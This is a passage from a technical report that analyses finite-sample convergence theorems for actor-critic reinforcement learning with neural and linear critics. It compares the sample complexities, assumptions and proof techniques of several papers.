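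Çaycı and colleagues run about $e^{-4}$ critic updates per actor update, and the actor draws another $e^{-4}$ samples to fit its update direction. Entropy regularisation reduces the number of actor updates to about $1/e$, so reaching the regularised goal takes $e^{-5}$ samples in total. For the original reward, they need $e^{-2}$ actor updates and $e^{-6}$ samples. The required critic width is $e^{-2}$ in both cases, but the actor's rises from $e^{-4}$ to $e^{-8}$ because a weaker pull towards the initial weights lets the actor's weights move further.

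These rates omit the multiplier $M=C_\infty(1+1/\pi_{\min})$ from the actor's bound. The critic's error must be at most $(1-\gamma)e/M$. Substituting that into the paper's critic theorem gives a run length proportional to $M^4/((1-\gamma)^6e^4)$, but the paper's corollary gives $M^2/((1-\gamma)^2e^4)$. The exponent of $e$ is the same in both, but $M$ was about a billion in the earlier example with $\lambda=0.1$, so $M^4$ is about $10^{36}$.

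Both theorems assume independent samples. Çaycı and colleagues justify this by noting that implementations usually train on stored transitions in random order (experience replay), so real data are neither independent nor drawn in order from a single trajectory.

### One Bellman backup per actor update

The critic can also learn by regression. In *Single-Timescale Actor-Critic Provably Finds Globally Optimal Policy*, Fu, Yang and Wang (2020) compute the targets $r+\gamma Q_k(s',a')$ with the old critic $Q_k$ held fixed, then fit a new critic $Q_{k+1}$ to them by gradient descent. This is one approximate Bellman backup with the operator $\mathcal T^{\pi_{k+1}}$. The actor then updates again, although one backup does not give the values of the current policy.

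They call the method single-timescale because it applies the Bellman operator to the critic once before each actor update, while earlier methods, in their terminology, apply it infinitely often. With a linear critic, least squares solves the backup in closed form. With a neural critic, the backup takes an inner loop of $N_c$ gradient steps with the actor frozen. In this report's terms, the method therefore has a batch critic with $H=N_c$, rather than updating both networks once per environment step.

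A single backup is enough because the policy changes slowly. Let $x_k$ be the largest error of $Q_k$ as an estimate of $Q^{\pi_k}$, let $d$ be the largest change in the true values from one policy to the next, and let $f$ be the largest error of the regression. Since the Bellman operator shrinks differences by a factor $\gamma$,

$$x_{k+1}\le\gamma(x_k+d)+f,$$

and the error settles at no more than $(\gamma d+f)/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma=0.9$ this is $9d+10f$. The actor uses the multiplicative update with step size $1/\sqrt K$, so $d$ is of order $1/\sqrt K$, the same order as the error the actor makes with exact values.

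In the one-state example with two equally likely actions, an exact backup multiplies the common part of the error by 0.9 and removes the difference between the actions' errors, whatever the kernel. One mean TD step with kernel value $\rho=0.9$ multiplies the common part by 0.905 and the difference by 0.95. With regression, the difficulty of separating similar inputs moves to the inner loop.

This recursion uses the largest error over all state-action pairs, which regression on samples does not control. Fu and colleagues instead use average errors, which pass through backups under many successive policies. They therefore need a stronger concentrability condition that covers the states reached by any sequence of policies. They also assume that backing up any function in the critic's class gives another function in that class.

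With linear models, about $K$ samples per backup suffice, for a total of $e^{-4}$ samples. With deep ReLU networks, the theorem uses $K^6$ gradient steps for each of the two networks, for a total of $e^{-14}$. The sixth power comes from the actor. As in the natural gradient method of Wang and colleagues, the growing factor on the network's output and the division by the step size together multiply the fitting error by $K$. After $N_a$ gradient steps the root error of the fit is of order $N_a^{-1/4}$, so $K N_a^{-1/4}\le K^{-1/2}$ requires $N_a=K^6$. The critic appears to need fewer steps, because the linear theorem requires only a squared fitting error of order $1/K$, which a neural critic reaches with $N_c=K^2$.

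The printed width $m$ also grows as $K^6$, which looks too small. The part of the squared fitting error due to width falls only as $m^{-1/6}$, so it is $1/K$ at that width. The actor's fit requires $K^{-3}$, which would take a width that grows as $K^{18}$.

Regression also allows a critic to be trained without the NTK. In *On the Global Convergence of Natural Actor-Critic with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization*, Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2023) run $J$ backups per actor update and solve each regression as a convex problem. A ReLU unit is linear in its weights while the pattern of inputs that activate it stays fixed, so a least-squares fit over all possible patterns is convex. If the network has enough units, this convex problem is equivalent to the original regression, and the algorithm converts its solution back into the weights of a ReLU network.

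In place of the lazy regime, this approach needs a width above a threshold and a set of patterns that contains a good fit. There are usually too many patterns to list, so the algorithm draws random vectors $g_i$ and keeps the patterns they produce. The function it fits is then

$$\sum_i\mathbf 1\{g_i\cdot x>0\}\;x\cdot u_i,$$

which has the same features as the linearised ReLU network with initial weights $g_i$. The weights $u_i$ can move as far as a fixed norm limit allows, because no linearisation error grows with the distance.

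Gaur and colleagues state a sample complexity of $\tilde O(e^{-4}(1-\gamma)^{-4})$. Their pseudocode computes the regression target with the highest next value over actions, but their formula for the same step averages over the current policy, and only the average evaluates that policy.

### Correlated data and dropped samples

Data dropping, or sample thinning, keeps only one transition out of every $\tau$ in a trajectory, where $\tau$ is long enough for the chain to mix. This makes the remaining transitions nearly independent. The earlier chain mixes in about 66 steps, so 10,000 critic updates take about 660,000 environment steps.

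The method requires knowing the mixing time of every policy in the run. If $\tau$ is too small, the proof no longer applies, and if it is too large, the algorithm wastes data. According to Naskar and Aggarwal, *Closing the Gap* relies on thinning for its last-iterate guarantee of $\tilde O(e^{-3})$ samples.

Naskar and Aggarwal also compare their result with two other theorems for neural critics. For discounted problems, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) reach a gap of $T^{-1/2}$ after $T$ samples, up to approximation errors, but their algorithm needs the mixing time. For average-reward problems with a constraint, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) don't need the mixing time, but reach a gap of only $T^{-1/4}$. These rates correspond to $e^{-2}$ and $e^{-4}$ samples for a gap of $e$.

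The table below omits constants, logarithms and approximation errors. It gives the requirements of each theorem as printed.

| Work | Actor updates | Critic updates per actor update | Critic width | Data | Guarantee | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | $e^{-2}$ | $e^{-12}$ | $e^{-12}$ | independent | best iterate | $e^{-14}$ |
| Fu and colleagues, neural | $e^{-2}$ | $e^{-12}$ | $e^{-12}$ | independent | average iterate | $e^{-14}$ |
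| Çaycı and colleagues, regularised goal | $e^{-1}$ | $e^{-4}$ | $e^{-2}$ | independent | best iterate | $e^{-5}$ |
| Çaycı and colleagues, original goal | $e^{-2}$ | $e^{-4}$ | $e^{-2}$ | independent | best iterate | $e^{-6}$ |
| Naskar and Aggarwal | $e^{-2}$ | logarithmic on average | $e^{-2}$ | trajectories of random length | average iterate | $e^{-2}$ |

### Why bias costs more than noise

The last row relies on the error term $\mathcal E_k$ in the actor's inequality being linear in the critic's error $e_k$, which the earlier proofs do not use. Because the critic's data are new, averaging over them with $\pi_k$ held fixed replaces $e_k$ in this term by its mean, the critic's bias. Random errors remain only in the inequality's second-order term, which is multiplied by the step size $\alpha$. The Cauchy–Schwarz step does not use this linearity, and instead bounds $\mathcal E_k$ by the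 root of the squared error, which includes the noise.

Naskar and Aggarwal make this precise for an actor that takes approximate natural gradient steps $w_k$ towards the exact direction $w_k^*$. Apart from the approximation error, their bound on the average gap is of order

$$\alpha+\frac{1}{\alpha K}+\frac1K\sum_k\Big(\mathbb{E}\big\|\mathbb{E}_k[w_k]-w_k^*\big\|+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\|w_k-w_k^*\|^2\Big),$$

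where $\mathbb{E}_k$ averages over the randomness of update $k$. With $K=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=1/\sqrt K=0.01$, a mean squared error of 1 adds only 0.01 to the gap, but a bias of 1 adds 1. To keep the gap at order $1/\sqrt K$, the squared error of the critic may stay of order 1, while its squared bias must fall to order $1/K$.

A linear critic can meet this requirement with short runs, but for a neural critic, projecting the weights onto a ball turns noise into bias. Suppose the true value is 5 and an estimate is 3 or 7 with equal probability, so it is unbiased. If the ball caps estimates at 6, the average falls to 4.5. The size of this bias depends on how often the weights reach the edge of the ball, and the proof bounds that probability using the mean squared error. The bound on the squared bias therefore falls only as $1/H$, like the bound on the squared error.

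A direct proof then needs $H=K$ critic updates per actor update, for a total of $T=K^2$ samples and a gap of $T^{-1/4}$, which is the rate of Satheesh and colleagues. Naskar and Aggarwal study the same kind of problem, where a dual variable raises the weight of the constraint whenever the policy violates it. They explain that this scheme needs many actor updates to control the violations, so the algorithm cannot use fewer samples by making fewer actor updates.

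### Randomising the length of the critic run

Multilevel Monte Carlo estimates the result of a long computation from short ones. It adds occasional corrections, which are larger the rarer they are. Let $Q_H$ be the critic after $H$ updates, let $H_0$ be a short base length and $H_{\max}$ the longest run allowed. The algorithm draws a level $G$ that equals $j$ with probability $2^{-j}$, for $j=1,2,\dots$, and returns

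$$\hat Q=Q_{H_0}+2^{G}\big(Q_{H_02^{G}}-Q_{H_02^{G-1}}\big)$$

if $H_02^G\le H_{\max}$, and just $Q_{H_0}$ otherwise. On average the factor $2^G$ cancels the probability $2^{-G}$, so the differences telescope. The mean of $\hat Q$ equals the mean of the longest run.

For example, let $H_0=10$ and $H_{\max}=80$, and suppose the true value is 10 and the critic's average estimates after 10, 20, 40 and 80 updates are 8, 9, 9.5 and 9.75.

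| Level drawn | Probability | Updates in the longest run | Average of $\hat Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 20 | $8+2\times1=10$ |
| 2 | 1/4 | 40 | $8+4\times0.5=10$ |
| 3 | 1/8 | 80 | $8+8\times0.25=10$ |
| 4 or more | 1/8 | 10 | 8 |

The overall average is $\tfrac78\times10+\tfrac18\times8=9.75$, the same as for an 80-update run. The average number of updates is $10+10+10+1.25=31.25$. The saving grows with the length of the run. If $H_{\max}$ were 10,240, the average number of updates would be about 100.

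The corrections add noise to the estimate. The correction at level $j$ is multiplied by $2^j$, so its squared size is multiplied by $4^j$, and it occurs with probability $2^{-j}$. The squared difference between the two runs falls as $1/(H_02^j)$ because both runs approach the same solution. Each level therefore adds about $1/H_0$ to the mean squared error, and all levels together add about $\log(H_{\max})/H_0$. The estimate has the bias of the longest run and, up to a logarithmic factor, the noise of the shortest, which suits an actor that tolerates noise but not bias.

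Finite width limits this trick because the linearisation error adds about $1/m$ to the squared difference between two runs, and this part doesn't shrink as the runs get longer. Multiplying it by $2^j$ and summing over levels gives $H_{\max}/(H_0m)$. This is why the theorem sets the width equal to $H_{\max}$, which is of order $T$.

Naskar and Aggarwal use the same technique again inside each critic update. The update uses a trajectory of random length $2^U$ instead of one transition, and combines averages over one transition, the first half of the trajectory, and the whole trajectory. The sampling bias is as small as that of a very long trajectory, but the average number of transitions used grows only logarithmically with that trajectory's length. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to discard data or know the mixing time.

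The theorem sets $K$, $H_{\max}$ and the longest trajectory to order $T$, and $H_0$ to about $4\ln T$. With all unspecified constants equal to 1 and $T=10{,}000$, the base run has 37 critic updates, and the average over all levels is 296. Each update uses about 13 transitions, so the critic needs about 3,850 transitions per actor update. Fitting the natural gradient direction takes another 1,100. The plain approach with $H=K$ would need about 130,000 transitions for the critic alone.

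The whole run uses about $5\times10^7$ transitions, compared with $10^4$ in the illustration, entirely because of logarithmic factors. The work is also uneven, since half of all actor updates need 74 critic updates but one in 256 needs 9,472. The theorem's $\tilde O(T)$ is the average number of transitions and doesn't include the computation and memory for training up to three copies of the critic at once.

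### What the order-optimal theorem assumes

Naskar and Aggarwal prove that the average gap is of order

$$\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\sqrt T}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{bias}}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}}},$$

up to logarithms of $T$, where $\varepsilon$ controls the probability of a bad random initialisation. The average constraint violation obeys the same bound. The last two terms are the errors of the policy class and the critic class, and they do not shrink with more data. The dependence on $T$ matches the known lower bound for average-reward reinforcement learning, so no algorithm can improve it by more than logarithmic factors.

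The analysis makes restrictive assumptions, including that the chain can reach every state from every other under every policy. This rules out the toy example, where the chain cannot return from state 2. The algorithm does not need the mixing time, but it still needs tuning because two step sizes contain constants that the user must supply, one for the curvature of the critic's problem and one for the curvature of the actor's.

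The printed network formula divides by an extra $\sqrt m$, just like the one in Tian and colleagues, so both theorems are informative only under the usual scaling.

The strictest condition is that all eigenvalues of the actor's Fisher matrix must stay above a constant $\mu_F>0$ at every policy. With one state, two actions and a single free score, the matrix is the number $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the first action. At $p=0.999$ this is about 0.001, so $\mu_F$ must be smaller the closer the policy gets to deterministic.

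The condition also excludes wide neural actors. With finitely many states and actions, the Fisher matrix has rank at most $|\mathcal S|(|\mathcal A|-1)$, because the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero in each state. If the actor has more weights than that, the matrix always has a zero eigenvalue. The theorem therefore requires an actor with fewer weights than state-action pairs, even though the critic is very wide, and the NTK analysis applies only to the critic.

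## Updating actor and critic together at finite width

The batch-critic theorems insert the critic's error bound for a frozen policy into the actor's bound. An online critic makes one update before the policy changes again, so it never finishes evaluating a policy. The proof has to bound the actor's and critic's errors together, and each bound contains the other error.

### The critic's lag

A one-number model shows the problem. The critic follows a moving target, the true value under the current policy, and each update closes 5 per cent of its error. The policy then changes by 0.001, which moves the target 10 times as far. This ratio is realistic: in the toy example, when the probability of moving is 0.1, the value of state 1 rises about 11 times as fast as that probability. The critic's error $e$ follows

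$$e\leftarrow 0.95\,e+0.01,$$

and settles at $0.01/0.05=0.2$.

Smaller steps don't remove this lag. If both step sizes fall by a factor of ten, the critic closes 0.5 per cent of its error per update, the target moves by 0.001, and the lag is still 0.2. For $\gamma=0.9$, a persistent error of 0.2 adds at least $2\times0.2/(1-\gamma)=4$ to the bound on the gap in the batch proof, because neither concentrability coefficient can be below 1. A batch critic with $H=100$ would cut the lag to less than 0.0001, but would use 100 times as much data.

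More generally, let $L$ be the ratio of target movement to policy movement, $u$ the size of the actor's average update direction, and $\lambda\beta$ the fraction of its error that the critic closes per update. The lag is then

$$\frac{L\,\alpha\,u}{\lambda\,\beta}.$$

A proof can make this small by shrinking $\alpha/\beta$ or by showing that $u$ goes to zero.

### Slowing the actor down

Two-timescale schemes shrink $\alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha=T^{-\sigma}$ and $\beta=T^{-\nu}$, the bound on the average squared gradient after $T$ steps has three terms. The squared lag is of order $T^{-2(\sigma-\nu)}$, the sampling noise in the critic is of order $\beta=T^{-\nu}$, and the actor's limited progress adds $1/(\alpha T)=T^{-(1-\sigma)}$. All three equal $T^{-2/5}$ when $\sigma=3/5$ and $\nu=2/5$, and no other choice of exponents gives a faster rate. This yields the $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ complexity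 that Wu and colleagues proved.

Without the lag term, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ could both be of order $T^{-1/2}$, and the other two terms would give a rate of $T^{-1/2}$, or $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples. For $\epsilon=0.01$, the lag therefore raises the number of samples needed from 10,000 to 100,000, ignoring constants.

### Letting the lag shrink with the gradient

Single-timescale proofs keep the step-size ratio $\alpha/\beta$ fixed and rely instead on the size of the policy gradient. The actor moves in the direction of this gradient, distorted by the critic's error. As the policy approaches a stationary point, the gradient shrinks, so the critic's target changes more slowly and the critic catches up.

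Let $x$ be the root mean square of the gradient's length over the run, $z$ the root mean square of the critic's error, and $b$ the factor by which a critic error distorts the actor's direction. The actor's average direction then has size at most about $x+bz$. The two coupled inequalities are

$$x\le A+b\,z,\qquad z\le B+r\,(x+b\,z),\qquad r=\frac{L\alpha}{\lambda\beta}.$$

The first holds because each actor step raises $J$ by about $\alpha$ times the squared gradient, minus a loss due to the critic's error, and $J$ is bounded above. The second adds the critic's starting error and noise to the lag formula. When both step sizes are of order $T^{-1/2}$, so are $A^2$ and $B^2$.

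Substituting the first inequality into the second gives

$$z\le\frac{B+rA}{1-2br},\qquad\text{provided } 2br<1.$$

In the tracking model, suppose the policy changes by 0.001 because $\alpha=0.001$ and the direction has size 1. Then $r=0.2$. With $b=1$ and $A=B=0.05$, the critic's error is at most $0.06/(1-2br)=0.06/0.6=0.1$ and the gradient is at most 0.15. At $\alpha=0.0025$ the denominator reaches zero. The algorithm may still converge with larger steps, but these inequalities no longer prove it.

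In control theory, this requirement is called a small-gain condition. A feedback loop is stable if a disturbance comes back smaller after one trip around it. The ratio of step sizes must therefore be small as well as constant. *A Small Gain Analysis of Single Timescale Actor Critic* (Olshevsky and Gharesifard, 2022) applied the argument to this problem.

### Noisy steps and moving data

The argument above concerns the actor's average direction. Individual updates are noisy and do not shrink, even at a stationary point. If the proof bounded the target's movement by the size of each sampled update, the lag would stay at 0.2.

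Noise in the target causes less error than steady movement because it has no consistent direction. If the target moves by 0.01 at each step with a random sign, the critic's root mean square error is $0.01/\sqrt{1-0.95^2}\approx0.032$. Reducing both step sizes a hundredfold cuts this error to about 0.003, whereas the lag behind a steadily moving target would remain 0.2.

To use this cancellation, the proof needs the target to be a smooth function of the actor's weights, so that the random part of the target's movement averages to zero up to terms of order $\alpha^2$. This smoothness follows from other standard assumptions when the critic is linear, but the neural theorems below have to assume it.

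On a single trajectory, the data also lag behind the policy, because the current state depends on actions that earlier policies chose. Proofs usually handle this by comparing the real trajectory with an imaginary one in which the policy stopped changing $\tau$ steps ago, where $\tau$ is the mixing time. The imaginary trajectory has had time to reach the old policy's stationary distribution. Meanwhile the real policy keeps drifting, and the resulting differences accumulate over the $\tau$ steps to order $\tau^2\alpha$. Since $\tau$ grows as $\log T$, this gives the factor $\log^2T$ in the single-trajectory rates.

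For the chain that needs 66 steps to mix, this bound on the difference in probability is 1.1 when $\alpha=0.001$, updates have size 1 and action probabilities change at most as fast as the weights. That bound is useless because a difference in probability cannot exceed 1. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.0001 lowers it to 0.11.

### Whether online updating costs samples

Results for tables and linear critics show whether one critic update per step is wasteful in itself, since no linearisation error confuses the comparison.

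Updating actor and critic together does not worsen the exponent in the sample complexity of finding a stationary point. Olshevsky and Gharesifard show that $O(\epsilon^{-2})$ samples suffice with finitely many states and independent samples. Chen and Zhao get the same rate for infinitely many states and average reward, with an extra logarithmic factor when the data come from a single trajectory. They point out that stochastic gradient descent also needs $O(\epsilon^{-2})$ samples on general non-convex problems.

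Bounds for reaching the best policy took longer to establish. Kumar and colleagues (2025) track the sum $a$ of the policy's gap and the critic's squared error. With step size $\eta$ for both updates, each step reduces $a$ by order $\eta a^2$, because the squared gradient is at least proportional to the squared gap, while noise adds about $\eta^2$. So $a$ cannot fall much below $\sqrt\eta$, and getting there takes about $1/(\eta a)$ steps. An accuracy of $e$ therefore requires $\eta=e^2$ and $e^{-3}$ steps, or 1,000 for $e=0.1$, ignoring constants. To achieve this rate, their step sizes fall as $k^{-2/3}$ at step $k$, since the conventional $k^{-1/2}$ would need $e^{-4}$ steps.

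Less noise in the critic allows larger steps. Kumar, Dahan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum*, replace the critic's TD error with a running estimate

$$h_k=u_k+(1-\nu)\,(h_{k-1}-\hat u_k).$$

Here $u_k$ and $\hat u_k$ are the TD errors of one sampled transition under the current and the previous values and policies. Subtracting $\hat u_k$ corrects the running estimate for changes since the last step, so old information reduces noise without adding much bias. The critic draws its sample from a buffer that holds a fixed fraction of all past transitions. With step sizes of $k^{-1/2}$, the method needs $O(e^{-2})$ samples, which matches the known lower bound. But the buffer grows in proportion to the length of the run, and with a fraction of one tenth it holds 100,000 transitions after a million steps.

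Both of these papers assume that a constant $\lambda>0$ satisfies

$$\Delta^\top D\,(I-\gamma P)\,\Delta\ge\lambda\|\Delta\|^2$$

for every critic error $\Delta$, where $D$ holds the frequencies of the state-action pairs in the data and $P$ their transition probabilities. If $\Delta$ is non-zero at only one pair, the left-hand side is at most that pair's frequency times $\|\Delta\|^2$, so $\lambda$ cannot exceed the frequency of the rarest pair. In the toy example, a policy that moves with probability 0.999 allows at most $\lambda=0.0001$. As the policy approaches the best one, which always moves, $\lambda$ goes to zero. A fixed $\lambda$ is thus incompatible with the convergence that the theorems establish. The 2026 paper even states the condition for every positive weighting $D$. No single $\lambda$ can satisfy that, because a weighting may give one pair as little weight as it likes.

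Hamza and Chen avoid this difficulty by taking data from a separate fixed policy, whose frequencies do not change. Their actor replaces $\pi$ with $(1-\omega)\pi+\omega\tilde\pi$, where $\tilde\pi$ is an improved policy that the current critic suggests. Apart from the critic's error, the gap then shrinks by a constant factor per step when $\omega$ is constant, instead of by an amount proportional to the gap's square. The critic's squared error falls as $1/T$, so the gap falls as $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. Mixing two policies state by state is easy in a table, but a neural actor could only approximate the mixture, which would add another error.

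The table omits logarithmic factors. In the first two rows, $\epsilon$ bounds the average squared gradient, and in the other rows it bounds the gap between the last policy and the best.

| Work | States and actions | Critic | Reward | Data | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olshevsky and Gharesifard | both finite | linear | discounted | independent | $\epsilon^{-2}$ |
| Chen and Zhao | infinite states, finite actions | linear | average | one trajectory | $\epsilon^{-2}$ |
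| Kumar and colleagues, 2025 | both finite | table | discounted | independent | $\epsilon^{-3}$ |
| Kumar and colleagues, 2026 | both finite | table with momentum | discounted | independent for the actor, buffer for the critic | $\epsilon^{-2}$ |
| Hamza and Chen | both finite | table | discounted | one trajectory of a fixed policy | $\epsilon^{-2}$ |

An online critic therefore doesn't need more samples than a batch critic in these settings, at least in the exponent of $\epsilon$. The remaining question is what a neural critic adds.

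### A neural critic on finitely many states

The deep-network theorem of Fu and colleagues covers an algorithm that trains the critic in an inner loop, although their paper has "single-timescale" in its title. Tian, Paschalidis and Olshevsky (2023), in *Convergence of Actor-Critic Methods with Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, proved a bound for neural networks that update together, building on their own analysis of neural TD learning for a fixed policy. The state and action spaces are finite and the reward is discounted. The critic is a network of any depth with smooth activations, and the algorithm projects its weights onto a ball of constant radius. The actor can be any sufficiently smooth policy.

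Descriptions of their sampling conflict. The authors call it Markov sampling, whereas a later comparison by Chen, Zhang and co-authors refers to it as i.i.d. in the main text and as Markovian for the critic alone in a table. The algorithm itself settles the matter:

- The critic follows one continuing trajectory under the changing policy.
- For each actor update, the algorithm makes a fresh run of random length from the starting state and keeps only the last state-action pair, so that the state follows $d^\pi$ exactly.

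With $\gamma=0.9$, the fresh run takes nine transitions on average, so each step needs about ten transitions instead of one. The algorithm must also be able to return to the starting state at any time. The paper also analyses a simpler variant, in which the critic's states are drawn independently from the stationary distribution.

If both step sizes are of order $T^{-1/2}$, the theorem gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb{E}\|\nabla J(\theta_t)\|^2\le O\Big(\frac{\log^2T}{\sqrt T}\Big)+O(\epsilon_{\max})+\tilde O\Big(\frac1{\sqrt m}\Big),$$

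and the same bound for the critic's average error, which the authors measure with the quantity $\mathcal N$ from their TD analysis. Here $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the largest error, over all state-action pairs and policies, of the best critic in the class. With independent draws for the critic, the factor $\log^2T$ disappears. Ignoring constants and approximation error, a squared gradient of 0.01 takes 10,000 steps and 10,000 units per layer.

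The proof ends with the small-gain argument in squared form. If $G$ and $Z$ are the actor's and critic's average squared errors, it shows that

$$G\le a_1Z+a_2,\qquad Z\le b_1G+b_2+b_3\sqrt Z,$$

and concludes that $Z\le(2b_2+b_3^2+2a_2b_1)/(1-2a_1b_1)$. This requires $2a_1b_1<1$, which limits the ratio of the step sizes, although the theorem itself asks only that both fall as $T^{-1/2}$. The printed actor update also carries a minus sign, so the algorithm as written treats the reward as a cost and minimises it.

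Tian and colleagues assume that every state keeps a minimum long-run frequency under every policy. They say this follows from their assumption that $\log\pi$ is smooth, since smoothness forces every action to have positive probability. The implication fails in the toy example, where a softmax actor gives both actions positive probability but the long-run frequency of state 1 is still zero because nothing leads back to it.

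### A neural critic on continuous spaces

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Actor-Critic Methods with Deep Neural Network Approximation*, object to the earlier theorem because a linear critic is already enough when there are finitely many states and actions. They also object that the $m^{-1/2}$ term leaves a constant error because practitioners do not increase the width during training, and they regard this error as a product of the proof technique. Their theorem covers continuous states and actions, average reward, and a single trajectory that supplies the data for both actor and critic updates.

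The algorithm is the online listing with a state-value critic $V_\omega$, a running estimate $\eta$ of the average reward, and projection of the critic's weights onto a ball of constant radius. The actor uses the TD error as its advantage estimate. Let $\omega^*(\theta)$ be the critic weights that best approximate the values of policy $\theta$, and let $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ be the largest root mean square error of that best approximation over all policies. With step sizes $1/\sqrt T$ for the critic and for $\eta$, and $c/\sqrt T$ for the actor, the theorem bounds three averages:

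$$\left.\begin{aligned}&\text{average of }\mathbb{E}\,(\eta_t-J(\theta_t))^2\\&\text{average of }\mathbb{E}\,\|\omega_t-\omega^*(\theta_t)\|^2\\&\text{average of }\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla J(\theta_t)\|^2\end{aligned}\right\}\le O\Big(\frac{\log^2T}{\sqrt T}\Big)+O(\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}).$$

The averages leave out the first $\tau_T$ steps, where $\tau_T$ is a mixing time that grows as $\log T$, and $T$ must be at least $2\tau_T$. No term contains the width $m$, but $m$ must exceed a constant.

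Write $Y$, $Z$ and $G$ for the three averages and $\delta$ for the right-hand side. Omitting all constants except $c$ and the critic's curvature $\lambda$, the coupled inequalities are

$$\begin{aligned}Y&\lesssim\delta+c\sqrt{YG},\\ Z&\lesssim\delta+\frac1\lambda\Big(\sqrt{YZ}+c\sqrt{Z(Y+Z)}+c\sqrt{ZG}\Big),\\ G&\lesssim\delta+\sqrt{G(Y+Z)}.\end{aligned}$$

An error in the reward estimate affects the critic without any factor $c$. But every closed loop of errors, such as from reward estimate to critic to actor and back, involves the movement of the policy and so contains a factor $c$. All three errors therefore vanish together if $c$ is small enough.

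The paper's condition can force $c$ to be extremely small. If every constant in the condition is 1 except $\lambda=0.1$, $c$ must be at most about $10^{-5}$. The actor's bound contains a term of about $2/(c\sqrt T)$, so guaranteeing a squared gradient of 0.1 would take about $4\times10^{12}$ steps.

The width term disappears because the proof expands the network around the moving target $\omega^*(\theta_t)$ instead of the initial weights. The linearisation error is then at most of order $\|\omega_t-\omega^*(\theta_t)\|^2/\sqrt m$, which shrinks as the critic approaches its target. If the network is wide enough, this error is smaller than the critic's contraction, which is of order $\lambda\|\omega_t-\omega^*(\theta_t)\|^2$. Tian and colleagues bound the same error by its largest value over the ball, which leaves a term of order $m^{-1/2}$.

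The approximation error $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ appears to the first power although the left-hand sides are squared, so an $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ of 0.01 allows gradients of length about 0.1. This weakness arises in both halves of the proof, which replace the critic's distance $\|\omega_t-\omega^*(\theta_t)\|$ and the gradient's length with constants where they multiply $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$. Keeping both factors would turn these error terms into multiples of $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}^2$.

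### The assumption that weights are identifiable

Both neural theorems assume that a change in the critic's weights always changes its outputs by a proportional amount. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, for some $\lambda_1>0$ and all weights $\omega$ in the ball,

$$\|V_\omega-V_{\omega^*(\theta)}\|\ge\lambda_1\|\omega-\omega^*(\theta)\|.$$

The online proof needs this assumption because the critic's target, $\omega^*$, moves. This movement adds an error proportional to the critic's distance from $\omega^*$ in weight space, but a TD update reduces the error in the outputs. Without the assumption, the critic could be far from $\omega^*$ while its outputs were nearly right, and nothing would move it closer. This problem does not arise with a batch critic, because the target is fixed during each run.

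Tian and colleagues give a different reason. Training may not find a good critic even if one exists, and they want to exclude poor points where a non-linear critic gets stuck. They note that for linear critics the condition reduces to linearly independent features, which many earlier papers assume. Chen and colleagues say the condition only separates optimal weights from suboptimal ones.

On a finite state space, the condition fails when the critic has more weights than there are inputs. The matrix of output gradients then has a non-trivial null space, and moving the weights a small distance $t$ along it changes the outputs only by order $t^2$. Tian and colleagues answer that real problems have far more states than weights, for instance when states are images. This is a fair defence of a narrow critic, but it rules out the infinite-width limit, in which their width term vanishes. For a million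 state-action pairs, a critic with two hidden layers and ten inputs can have at most about 995 units per layer, and $1/\sqrt{995}$ is about 0.03. The condition also conflicts with the usual NTK condition, because identifiable weights require at most as many weights as inputs, and a positive definite kernel matrix over all inputs requires at least as many.

Continuous state spaces have infinitely many inputs, so counting does not exclude the condition there. But the constant $\lambda_1$ depends on the width. For small moves in a direction $v$ of length 1, the assumption says that

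$$\int\big(\nabla_\omega V(s)\cdot v\big)^2ds\ge\lambda_1^2.$$

Adding this up over $p$ perpendicular directions, where $p$ is the number of weights, gives

$$\int\kappa(s,s)\,ds\ge p\,\lambda_1^2.$$

The tangent kernel $\kappa(s,s)$ stays of order 1 as the network widens, and states have length at most 1. So $\lambda_1^2$ is at most of order $1/p$, and with one hidden layer $p$ is proportional to $m$.

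The proof needs the linearisation error, of order $1/\sqrt m$, to be smaller than a multiple of the curvature $\lambda=\lambda_1^2\lambda_2$, where $\lambda_2$ comes from the exploration condition below. But the curvature falls at least as fast as $1/m$, which undermines the claim that a large constant width is enough. Quadrupling the width halves the error but divides the curvature by at least four, so the requirement eventually fails as the network widens. The step-size ratio $c$ also becomes very small, because it must be of order $\lambda^2$ for small $\lambda$. At $\lambda=10^{-4}$, with the other constants at 1, $c$ would be about $10^{-11}$.

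The same calculation shows that Tian and colleagues' curvature constant is also at most of order $1/p$, so constants that the theorem treats as independent of $m$ in fact depend on it.

For a fixed policy, Ke and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing only the weight directions that affect the outputs. Neither online theorem uses this approach, and a proof that used it would also have to show that the target moves smoothly within those directions as the policy changes.

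### The exploration condition and constant functions

Chen and colleagues also assume that for some $\lambda_2>0$, every policy and every critic network $V$,

$$\int\mu_\theta(s)\,V(s)\,\big(V(s)-(P_\theta V)(s)\big)\,ds\ge\lambda_2\int V(s)^2\,ds.$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ is the policy's stationary distribution, and $(P_\theta V)(s)$ is the average of $V$ at the next state. They justify the condition by showing that it fails without exploration. If a policy never visits some region, a function that is non-zero only there makes the left-hand side zero. This argument correctly shows that the condition requires exploration, but exploration is not enough to guarantee the condition.

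Any non-zero constant function violates the inequality, however well the policy explores. Averaging a constant over next states leaves it unchanged, so the left-hand side is zero and the right-hand side is positive. This happens because average-reward TD learning determines values only up to an additive constant. For example, adding 5 to every value leaves $r-\eta+V(s')-V(s)$ unchanged. Discounting removes the problem because it multiplies the next state's value by $\gamma$, so a non-zero constant function gives a left-hand side proportional to $1-\gamma$.

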